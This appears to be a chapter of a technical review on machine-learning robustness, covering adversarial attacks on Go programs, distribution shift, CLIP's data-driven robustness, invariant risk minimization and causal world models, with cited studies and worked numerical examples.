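### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These opponents lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by leading it into blunders that involve a type of position it misjudges. This happened in a game where robustness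 should be easier to achieve, because an attacker can only make legal moves, a program can generate as many practice games as its developers have the computing power for, and a stronger player should be harder to exploit.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the weakness to its training, and it then defended well against the original opponent. But a newly trained opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

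Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. The final program beat almost every opponent it had trained against, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of their games at a moderate search depth. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which has a different inductive bias, did not remove the weakness either.

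These results are evidence against the idea that high average ability brings robustness. They are also hard to explain as a trade-off with accuracy, since playing the troublesome positions correctly is better Go. But they do not show that every learner must have such a weakness. Go is a finite game, so a perfect strategy exists that no opponent can exploit, and human players easily learn to handle the positions that defeat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practices only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

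### When nobody is searching

An error can lie close to an input and still be very unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photo is at distance δ from a flat border beyond which the network errs. A search can find the direction straight to the border. A random change of the same length in 3,072 dimensions typically moves the photo only about δ/55 toward the border or away from it, so it will almost never cross. The network in the spheres experiment made no errors on 20 million random points. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will seldom encounter a street sign that someone has altered to deceive it.

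Adversarial examples can still reveal a weakness that matters in ordinary use. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) links them to errors on visibly grainy photos. If random noise with standard deviation σ in each color value makes a network err on 1% of the noisy versions of a photo, and the border of the error region is flat, then the nearest error is only 2.33σ from the original photo. The noise moves the photo by about 55σ. In two cases in the paper, this calculation predicted errors at distances of 0.081 and 0.246, and a search found them at 0.159 and 0.189. The agreement is rough, but it suggests that many adversarial examples lie in the same error regions that noise sometimes reaches. This argument does not cover changes of place, lighting or equipment, which are neither random noise nor small.

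People who don't think of themselves as attackers also search for errors. Suppose that software for screening job applications wrongly accepts one in a hundred versions of an unsuitable application. If each version succeeds or fails independently, an applicant who keeps rewording it has an 87% chance of being wrongly accepted within 200 attempts.

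## Whether broader training data removes the problem

A single labeled photo with a yellow corner is enough to rule out x XOR y. This suggests a general way to remedy brittleness by collecting training data from so many conditions that a system encounters only familiar ones in use. Adding examples of a missing condition raises its weight ratio above zero, so the standard guarantee can apply again. Large collections of images and text from the web come closest to such data so far.

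### Effective robustness

Accuracy under distribution shift is a misleading measure of robustness, because a model that is better in general will also do better on unfamiliar photos. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that scores 80% on ordinary photos and 75% on shifted ones with a model that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

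To separate robustness from general accuracy, they took 78 standard models trained on the ImageNet photo collection and fitted a curve β, which gives the accuracy to expect under a shift for each level of ordinary accuracy. Then

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy).

One of their tests is ImageNetV2, a new set of photos that other researchers collected by imitating the way ImageNet was made. People do about equally well on both sets, but models do worse on the new one. The curve predicts a drop in accuracy of 8.6 points for EfficientNet-L2, a network trained on 300 million additional images. The actual drop was 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points, and the extra data had closed about an eighth of the gap.

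Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a method meant to increase robustness. Most of these methods did little to improve robustness to natural changes in the data. Resistance to adversarial examples had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several kinds of natural shift, and it did not help consistently. For example, one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

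### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined more than 3,000 trained models and found that accuracy under shift often closely follows ordinary accuracy. When they rescaled each accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p), the function used in the bound for spheres, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite photos from later years. On small photos, old methods such as nearest neighbors followed the same line as modern networks. Changing the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the available photos, only moved a model along the line.

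Suppose such a line lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by a fixed amount, and a model with 75% ordinary accuracy scores 63% under the shift. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy would score about 83%, and one with 99% would score 97.6%. The loss shrinks from 12 points to 1.4, so more data of the same kind can nearly eliminate it if the data brings ordinary accuracy close to 100%. However, the shift multiplies the number of errors by about 1.5 for the model with 75% ordinary accuracy and by 2.4 for the model with 99%.

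Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data does not predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumors in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital. Networks that scored 95% on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each type of network over ten training runs did not remove the variation. We would expect this pattern from underspecification, and it means developers can't rely on better accuracy on familiar data to make a network robust.

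### CLIP leaves the line

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to score far higher on many tests with shifted data than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it to match 400 million images with their captions. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. It reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%.

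Two results in the same paper suggest that this robustness depended on the training data. Training a simple classifier on top of CLIP with ImageNet's photos raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy under shift. This additional training on a narrow collection removed most of the effective robustness. CLIP also read only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a basic statistical method that works directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling these digits.

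CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of data, the kind of data, the captions used in training, the phrases used in classification, and the training objective. Earlier experiments had ruled out the amount of data, since training on random subsets does not move a model off the line relating accuracy on standard test data to accuracy on shifted data.

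To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained some models on the photos with this text and others on the same photos with ordinary class labels. Both groups followed the same line, far below CLIP. They then removed most of the language from training on about 15 million varied photos from Flickr. Their model learned first from the images alone, then from crude labels they made by searching the captions for class names. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, while the CLIP model scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

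Changing the phrases or the training objective also gave little or no benefit. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let engineers use varied images from the web without labeling them.

### Coverage or extrapolation

Diverse data could help in two ways. The training images may already include the supposedly new conditions (coverage), or their variety may help a model learn general features that also work in conditions absent from its training data (extrapolation). CLIP's success on a test of sketches could have either cause, because web data contain many sketches.

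Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to remove the training data's coverage of the test sketches. They combined about 200 million web images with ImageNet's training photos. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photo and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that photo. This removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. It scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photos. For a model with that score, the line predicts only about 14% on sketches, so its effective robustness was still about 31 points.

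The method deleted only close matches, so this result is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the training data could still contain sketches of cats, and a model could learn from those what sketches look like in general. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures, in a version of the data with close matches to six test sets removed.

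For the new experiment, they removed the whole style from the training data. They labeled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and kept 57 million web images that it confidently identified as photographs. They then trained CLIP models on this set and on two others of the same size. The table gives percent accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images in the wrong style.

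| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most of the rendition tests, models trained only on photographs reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random web images, and this ratio did not visibly change between 4 million and 57 million training images. More than half of the accuracy on renditions therefore depended on having renditions in the training data. With photographs alone, effective robustness fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet.

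There was some extrapolation too, since 17.8% is well above chance. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But the classifier was only about 98% precise, so around a million of the 57 million images may not have been ordinary photographs, and there may have been less extrapolation than it appears.

### The price of covering rare concepts

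If models depend on coverage, it matters how much data they need to cover rare cases. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five collections of images and captions. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. Performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency.

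Suppose each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency adds 10 points of accuracy. A concept with 100 training images is then 40 points behind one with a million. Collecting ten times as many images from the same sources raises both by 10 points, so the gap stays at 40 until accuracy on the common concept approaches 100%. Collecting from other parts of the web may not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare there too. Concept frequencies in the four collections compared had a correlation of at least 0.63 for every pair.

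The trend persisted after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images. These checks make simple duplication an unlikely explanation. But they do not show what would happen if one concept became more common and nothing else changed, and rare concepts may be harder to recognize for other reasons.

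In the same study, Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. More encouragingly, among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap shrank as ImageNet scores rose.

### Skills that transfer

The strongest argument for scale is that a model trained on enough tasks acquires general skills it can apply to tasks absent from its data, so the data need not cover every situation. One such skill is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Another is reasoning, which developers now train by reinforcement learning.

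People can use broad knowledge in place of a lot of specific experience. Radford and colleagues asked five people to identify 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Their average accuracy rose from 54% to 76% after they saw one photo of each breed, and nearly all the improvement was on images they had been unsure about. In-context learning might let a model adapt as quickly, but it is less useful against brittleness because someone has to notice that conditions have changed before they can supply examples of the new conditions.

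These skills are hard to test in commercial models because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the training data contain. According to He and colleagues, whose models gained little from practicing skills one at a time, most research on combining skills has studied in-context learning or training on worked solutions, and much less has studied reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the problem of unknown data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by creating all of their training data. They trained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial arithmetic word problems in which they controlled the number of operations and the setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

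In the first experiment, the models were trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then by reinforcement learning on problems of a chosen length. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 128 attempts got every step and the answer right. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations made more problems of that length solvable. It also made more problems with 15 to 20 operations solvable, though neither training stage included problems that long, so the models did extrapolate. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but did not make any more problems solvable.

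The second experiment varied the setting of the problems. The models first learned from long and short problems in one setting, but saw only two-operation problems, if any, in another. They then practiced equally on both settings, with problems of up to 20 operations. Practice did not transfer the skill to the second setting if that setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the original data, but if it had made up 1%, the models learned to solve even the longest problems there.

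One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right. If the model never solves a problem in the new setting, it never receives a reward to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training a model on problems it fails at first but solves in some attempts. As the model improves, it can solve some harder problems, and engineers can repeat the process with those.

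These results support a middle position. The models' skills extended beyond the training data, and a small amount of exposure to a new setting was enough for them to carry long chains of reasoning into it, but almost none was too little. The measure is also lenient, since a model that solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128, and a user usually relies on the first answer. The models were tiny by current standards, so larger ones might need less exposure.

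### Removed or moved outward

On this evidence, broader training data mostly shift brittleness to rarer conditions, although models can extrapolate some way beyond their data. This is still a large practical benefit, because failures in rare conditions affect fewer uses. But those failures are also harder to find. By the rule of three, a condition that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as many random test cases to catch. The long tail of rare situations shrinks slowly as data grow, so broader data could keep reducing brittleness for a long time without eliminating it.

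The most direct way to test whether broader data removes brittleness or only moves it outward is to exclude one condition from training completely while increasing everything else. If scale removes brittleness, models trained without the condition should gradually catch up with models trained with it. In the experiment with photographs and renditions, the ratio stayed near 0.4, which suggests that the brittleness only moved outward. But the largest training set in that experiment had 57 million images, while CLIP's had 400 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger sets because the ratio was so stable, which is a reasonable extrapolation but still an extrapolation.

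Successive tests of new conditions would also help. If brittleness is only shifting to new conditions, newer models will do well on old tests but lose about as much accuracy on each new one as their predecessors did. If brittleness is disappearing, the losses on new tests will shrink too. The tests must not consist of cases chosen because a particular model fails on them. Taori and colleagues examined one test made only of photos that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. More accurate models gained at least 8 points on it for every point they gained on ImageNet, so rapid progress on such a test may mean little more than that newer models make different mistakes.

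## Learning what stays the same across environments

Broader training data adds conditions to the training set, while another approach uses the differences between conditions to decide which relations to trust. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its photos stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so it classifies them by landscape and fails on a cow on a beach. If the photos come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other stand on grass, the link between cows and grass varies, which makes it less reliable than the link between cows and their shape, which is the same in both countries.

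An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as a country, a hospital or a year. An invariant predictor is a rule whose relation to the answer stays the same in every environment considered. Engineers usually shuffle the data from all environments together before training. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroys the information about which relations vary between environments.

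Unlike the colored pixel, the landscape helps a learner in both countries, so lowering training error conflicts with ignoring the landscape. More photos from the same countries would not remove this conflict, so something else has to make the learner stop using the feature.

### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three numbers. X1 could be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the disease it causes, and X2 the strength of a symptom. The task is to predict Y from the other two, where

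X1 = noise with variance s,

Y = X1 + noise with variance s,

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1.

The value of s differs between environments. A learner that knows X1 and X2 has two noisy estimates of Y, one with an error variance of s and the other with an error variance of 1. Least squares, the standard method of minimizing the average squared error, gives the more precise estimate more weight:

prediction = X1/(1 + s) + s X2/(1 + s).

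The weights on X1 and X2 are 0.5 and 0.5 at s = 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 at s = 9. The best rule that uses only X1 is Y = X1 in both cases. Pooling data from different environments does not help a learner find this rule. With equal amounts of data from environments where s is 10 and 20, least squares still gives X2 a weight of 15/16.

Now suppose X2's link to Y reverses sign in deployment, so that X2 = −Y + noise. The table gives the average squared error of three rules when s is 9.

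| Rule | Link as in training | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 X1 + 0.9 X2 | 0.9 | 62.5 |
| X1 | 9 | 9 |
| Always 0 | 18 | 18 |

The least-squares rule becomes much worse than a rule that ignores the patient. The invariant rule avoids this failure, but under ordinary conditions its error is ten times that of least squares. It does better on average only if the reversal affects more than about 13% of cases.

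A rule that always predicts 0 is also invariant, so invariance alone does not make a rule useful. Arjovsky and colleagues state that, in causal models of this kind, the rule with the lowest worst-case error predicts Y from all its direct causes and nothing else. They allow the other variables to change in any way but require the average relation between Y and its causes to stay the same. A concept shift that alters how exposure causes disease would therefore make this rule fail too.

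### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) had already used invariance to search for causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction, tests for each subset of the features the hypothesis that a single linear rule based on that subset leaves errors that have the same distribution in every environment and are independent of the features in the subset. It discards the subsets for which the data contradict this hypothesis and returns the features that all the remaining subsets share.

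Suppose the noise in Y and X2 always has a variance of 1, but X1 has a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in another. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. X2 alone fails because its best weight changes from 2/3 to 5/6. X1 alone passes. X1 and X2 together also pass, because the link between Y and X2 has not changed and the weights stay at 0.5 each. The two subsets that pass have only X1 in common, so the method returns X1.

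If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with at least 95% probability. Whenever it passes, the method returns only true causes, because it returns only variables that appear in every passing subset. This guarantee does not require the user to know what differs between the environments. However, the method may miss causes. If only X2's link had changed between the two environments, the empty subset would also have passed, and the method would have returned nothing.

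Peters and colleagues applied the method to gene-knockout experiments, in which researchers disable genes and measure the activity of others. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than in ordinary observations. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which made the second gene a plausible cause.

The method becomes impractical with many features, since 30 features already have over a billion subsets. It also requires the noise in Y to be the same in every environment. In the example by Arjovsky and colleagues, s affects that noise, so even X1 alone would fail the test. Photos pose a more basic problem, because individual pixels are not meaningful causes.

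### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues developed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for networks that learn their own features. IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into an answer. It minimizes total error over all training environments, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment separately. A representation that keeps information about the landscape should fail this condition, because the best way to use that information differs between countries.

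Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment each time the representation changes. The practical version treats Φ as the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a number w, and asks whether moving w slightly away from 1 would reduce the error. Training minimizes

sum over environments of [R(Φ) + λ (dR(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where R is the average error in the environment and λ determines how much invariance matters.

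In the example with X1 and X2, the rule 0.1 X1 + 0.9 X2 has no penalty at s = 9, but it has one at s = 1 because multiplying its predictions by about 0.73 would reduce the error. For a linear rule to avoid the penalty at two different values of s, the weight on X2 must be 0 and the weight on X1 must be 0 or 1. This leaves Y = 0 and Y = X1. Y = X1 has the lower error, so two environments are enough here.

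Arjovsky and colleagues then tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a rule based on shape could be at most 75% accurate. Each digit was red or green. The color matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Plain training, which minimizes the error on the pooled training data, gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given the digits in gray scored 73.0% in the test.

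The comparison gave IRM an advantage, because its settings were chosen partly by their results in the test environment. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods. IRM still had a clearly lower test error than plain training. But choosing among the IRM networks using only the training environments would have led to one that did worse in the test than always answering 0, the midpoint between the two labels.

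### How many environments it takes

A combination of spurious features can look invariant even if none of the features is invariant on its own. Suppose grass and brightness both help to distinguish cows from camels. In one country, grass has an average score of 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and brightness has averages of 3 and −3. In another country, the figures for grass and brightness are swapped. If the random variation is the same in both countries, the sum of the two scores predicts the animal equally well in each, with averages of 4 and −4. In a third country where both links are reversed, the sum would predict the wrong animal.

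Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while d "environmental" features have a relation to it that varies between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each environment. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and the learner considers only linear rules, IRM finds the right invariant predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, some rule that uses environmental features typically satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower training error than the right predictor. A problem with 1,000 environmental features could therefore require 1,001 environments.

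For nonlinear rules, even that many training environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that acts like the invariant predictor near the training environments and like the ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, it can match the invariant predictor on all but one in 10^54 training examples, so its penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it relies on the environmental features for nearly every input. If the links between those features and the label are also reversed strongly enough, its accuracy falls almost to zero.

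This proof shows that the objective allows such a rule, but not that training would find it. As with x XOR y, whether training finds it depends on the learner's inductive bias. Rosenfeld and colleagues also note that IRM would work if the training environments covered nearly all possible environments, but then plain training should work about as well.

A relation that is invariant in every training environment may still fail elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues construct environments that change continuously with a number between 0 and 1. Even a learner that has seen every environment numbered below 1/4 can't tell which relations will hold in the rest. They also prove that if environments vary analytically, meaning that their behavior over any small range determines their behavior everywhere, and there are finitely many possible inputs and answers, almost any two environments are enough to identify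 every invariant representation. But the user has to assume that the environments vary this way, so the learner still needs a bias, though now it concerns the environments rather than the rules.

### When the penalty misses the invariant rule

The practical penalty can also fail where the full condition would succeed. Kamath and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the colored digits in which the label is 1 or −1. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They assume unlimited data and use half the average squared error as the loss.

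| Method | Loss in the first training environment | Loss in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full condition | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the condition behind the practical penalty | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The practical penalty checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would help. One rule gives the label suggested by shape a score of 0.96 when color suggests the same label and 0.29 when it doesn't. This rule passes the check no matter how often color matches the label, even though it depends on color more than the plainly trained rule does. Adding training environments does not help if color matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

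All three rules still pick the label suggested by shape, so each would be right 90% of the time in the test. The penalty damages only their confidence here. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a similar task, IRM did about as well as plain training.

Limited data also causes problems because random variation makes every relation look slightly different in each environment. In another example, Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three environments by at most half a percentage point. The strict version of the practical condition then selected the rule that always outputs 0. A moderate penalty allows small differences, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

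Better objectives can avoid some of these failures. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a test loss of 0.29 for a modified objective on one version of the colored digits, compared with 0.47 for IRM, 0.73 for plain training and 0.24 for an ideal predictor. These were synthetic tasks with a known spurious feature, the setting where invariance methods should do best.

### Comparisons with plain training

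Domain generalization studies how to predict well in environments that are absent from the training data. The best-known comparison of its methods is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper. They tested nine algorithms on seven datasets, with three ways of choosing the algorithms' settings. Plain training, when carefully implemented, performed as well as the best methods on all seven datasets. The paper also argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, since an engineer can't choose them by results in an environment that nobody has seen yet.

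Later results on one benchmark with four environments show only small differences between methods. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists an average accuracy of 53.0% for plain training, 50.5% for IRM and 54.4% for Mixup, which trains on blends of examples. Nine other methods fall between IRM and Mixup. In the paper's own rerun, plain training scored 48.6%. The two results for plain training differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 3.9 points between the best and worst methods in the list.

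In 2024, Nastl and Hardt found that, on tabular data, predictors that used all the available features did better in new environments than predictors restricted to causal features.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why plain training often wins. First, the available environments are usually not enough to identify which features are invariant. Second, even when they are, the invariant features may predict the answer poorly in the environment where people use the system. The example with X1 and X2 illustrates the second reason, since dropping X2 raised the error from 0.9 to 9.

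The way people label data may also affect how much invariance helps. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when annotators label a photo by looking at it, the relation between photo and label is often stable, which favors plain training. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from a source other than the input, as when a system predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

Salaudeen and colleagues replied in 2025 that many benchmarks cannot show the benefit of invariance. In the same example, suppose plain training at s = 9 produces the rule 0.1 X1 + 0.9 X2, and a benchmark tests it at s = 1 without reversing X2's link. The rule's error is 0.82, while the invariant rule's is 1, so plain training does better even though its weights are no longer optimal in the new environment. The invariant rule can do better on a test only if the spurious feature becomes misleading or much less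 useful.

The choice of training environments also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments on colored digits where the link between color and label was reversed in one environment. Standard methods did badly in that environment and well in the others. Adding an environment where color was linked to label in the usual direction, but more weakly, left a large gap between typical and worst-case accuracy, whereas adding a second reversed environment made the gap much smaller, because the methods could then learn from the other environments that color was unreliable.

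The reply weakens the objection to invariance methods, but it also limits when they are useful. If the benchmarks resemble the changes that systems usually encounter, then most spurious features remain useful most of the time, and dropping them makes a system less accurate. Invariance is worth that loss of accuracy where reversals are common or very harmful, but these benchmarks do not measure how often those conditions hold.

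### Using a few labels or the order of the data

Kostin and colleagues study a compromise in which the learner also has a few labeled examples from the deployment environment. In their example, doctors want to predict skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. They know that one group of symptoms looks different in the new population because skin tones differ, but they don't know whether the other group has changed too. They can use the causes alone or add the second group of symptoms, and a few diagnosed patients from the new population can help them choose.

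For linear prediction, the number of labeled examples needed to choose reliably grows in proportion to

log(number of candidate rules)/Δ,

where Δ is the gap in deployment error between the best candidate and the others. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ² instead. If Δ is 0.01, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is the difference between 100 examples and 10,000. The method of Kostin and colleagues achieves the smaller number if there is enough training data and the inputs have not changed too much.

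They also prove that no algorithm can reliably do better. When the candidates are almost equally good, a small sample isn't enough to choose between them, but a wrong choice does little harm. Larger changes in the causal relations tend to produce larger gaps between the candidates, so causal knowledge helps most under the large shifts that make plain training fail.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need separate environments, only data kept in the order it was collected. A network learns features that are useful for the task but that look to a detector as if they all came from one unchanging distribution. The detector measures the distance from each new item to its nearest neighbor among the earlier ones, then ranks that distance. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that the ranks are not random, and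 a growing fortune is a sign of a shift. Without a shift, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of multiplying the stake by 100 at any point. Training penalizes features that let the gambler win.

In a simulation, Majumdar trained a robot on tables whose color changed slightly over time. A robot trained the usual way failed when the color was very different, but one trained with the new method still worked. However, hiding every change can remove useful features. In the example with X1 and X2, the spread of X1 itself changes with s, so features that look the same in every environment would have to leave out part of the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues raised this objection to earlier methods that match the distribution of features across environments. The new method also needs the training data to vary. If every table had been the same color, the detector would have found no change, and the method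 would not have trained the robot to ignore color.

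## Whether robustness requires a causal model

Invariance methods look for relations that have held in every environment so far. A causal model also predicts what will happen when someone changes part of the system. Suppose a factory's records show that hot machines usually vibrate. An engineer considering a cooling system needs to know whether cooling a machine would stop the vibration, and the records alone may not show that.

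### Two causal directions behind the same data

Suppose that 40% of the machines are hot and vibrate, 40% are cool and steady, 10% are hot and steady, and 10% are cool and vibrate. Heat may cause the vibration, in which case a hot machine vibrates with probability 0.8 and a cool one with probability 0.2. Or vibration may cause the heat through friction, in which case a vibrating machine is hot with probability 0.8 and a steady one with probability 0.2. Both explanations produce the same percentages, so more records of the same kind can't distinguish them.

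An intervention fixes a variable from outside, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) explains that this removes the influence of the variable's usual causes. A cooling system that keeps every machine cool would reduce the share that vibrate from 50% to 20% if heat causes vibration, but would leave it at 50% if vibration causes heat.

The difference matters for decisions. Suppose that running a steady machine earns 1, running a vibrating one loses 2, and stopping a machine earns nothing. Running a machine is then better than stopping it only if the probability of vibration is below 1/3. With the cooling system, the engineer should run the machines if heat is the cause, for an average gain of 0.4 per machine, and stop them if vibration is the cause, because running them would then lose an average of 0.5 per machine.

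Installing a cooling system on machines causes a covariate shift only if heat causes vibration, because a machine at a given temperature is then as likely to vibrate as before. Otherwise, the cooling also changes the relation between temperature and vibration. An engineer who sees only that the machines have become cooler can't tell which kind of shift has happened.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Observational questions are about how often hot machines vibrate, interventional ones about what would happen if we cooled them, and counterfactual ones about whether a machine that broke yesterday would have survived if we had cooled it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that answers at a higher level determine those at the levels below. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that answers at a lower level almost never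 determine those at a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) states that observational data "underdetermine interventional and counterfactual quantities" for almost all causal models.

Observational data can leave out a lot of information about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which the missing information grows in proportion to n², even with infinite data. Assumptions can sometimes supply what is missing. For example, researchers can't deliberately cause stress in pregnant women, but they can sometimes calculate its effect from observational data if they assume which variables influence which.

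### What a robust agent's choices reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any learner that copes with a large enough set of shifts must have causal knowledge.

The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables and makes one decision, whose payoff depends on the decision and on the environment. Regret here is the gap between the agent's average payoff and the best achievable average. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention fixes a variable or transforms it without regard to the others, for example by adding five degrees to every temperature. The agent knows which shift has occurred. This assumption makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without this knowledge could also cope when given it, by ignoring it.

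The proof assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, which holds for classifiers but not for most robots. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the variables include all common causes. Under these assumptions, the theorem covers almost all decision problems. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average.

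If the agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its choices determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. The factory shows how to extract the model. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that a cooled machine vibrates, and can watch the agent decide whether to run machines it cannot inspect. The observer sets up a lottery in which someone cools the machine with probability q and otherwise forces it to vibrate. The machine then vibrates with probability

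qp + (1 − q).

The agent should switch from stopping to running when the probability of vibration falls to 1/3. If it switches at q = 5/6, then p must be 0.2. A second lottery, between heating the machine and forcing it to run steadily, gives the probability of vibration in a heated machine. If the agent switches at q = 5/12, that probability is 0.8. The two probabilities differ, so heat influences vibration. If vibration caused the heat instead, both lotteries would give 0.5. The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works back through their causes.

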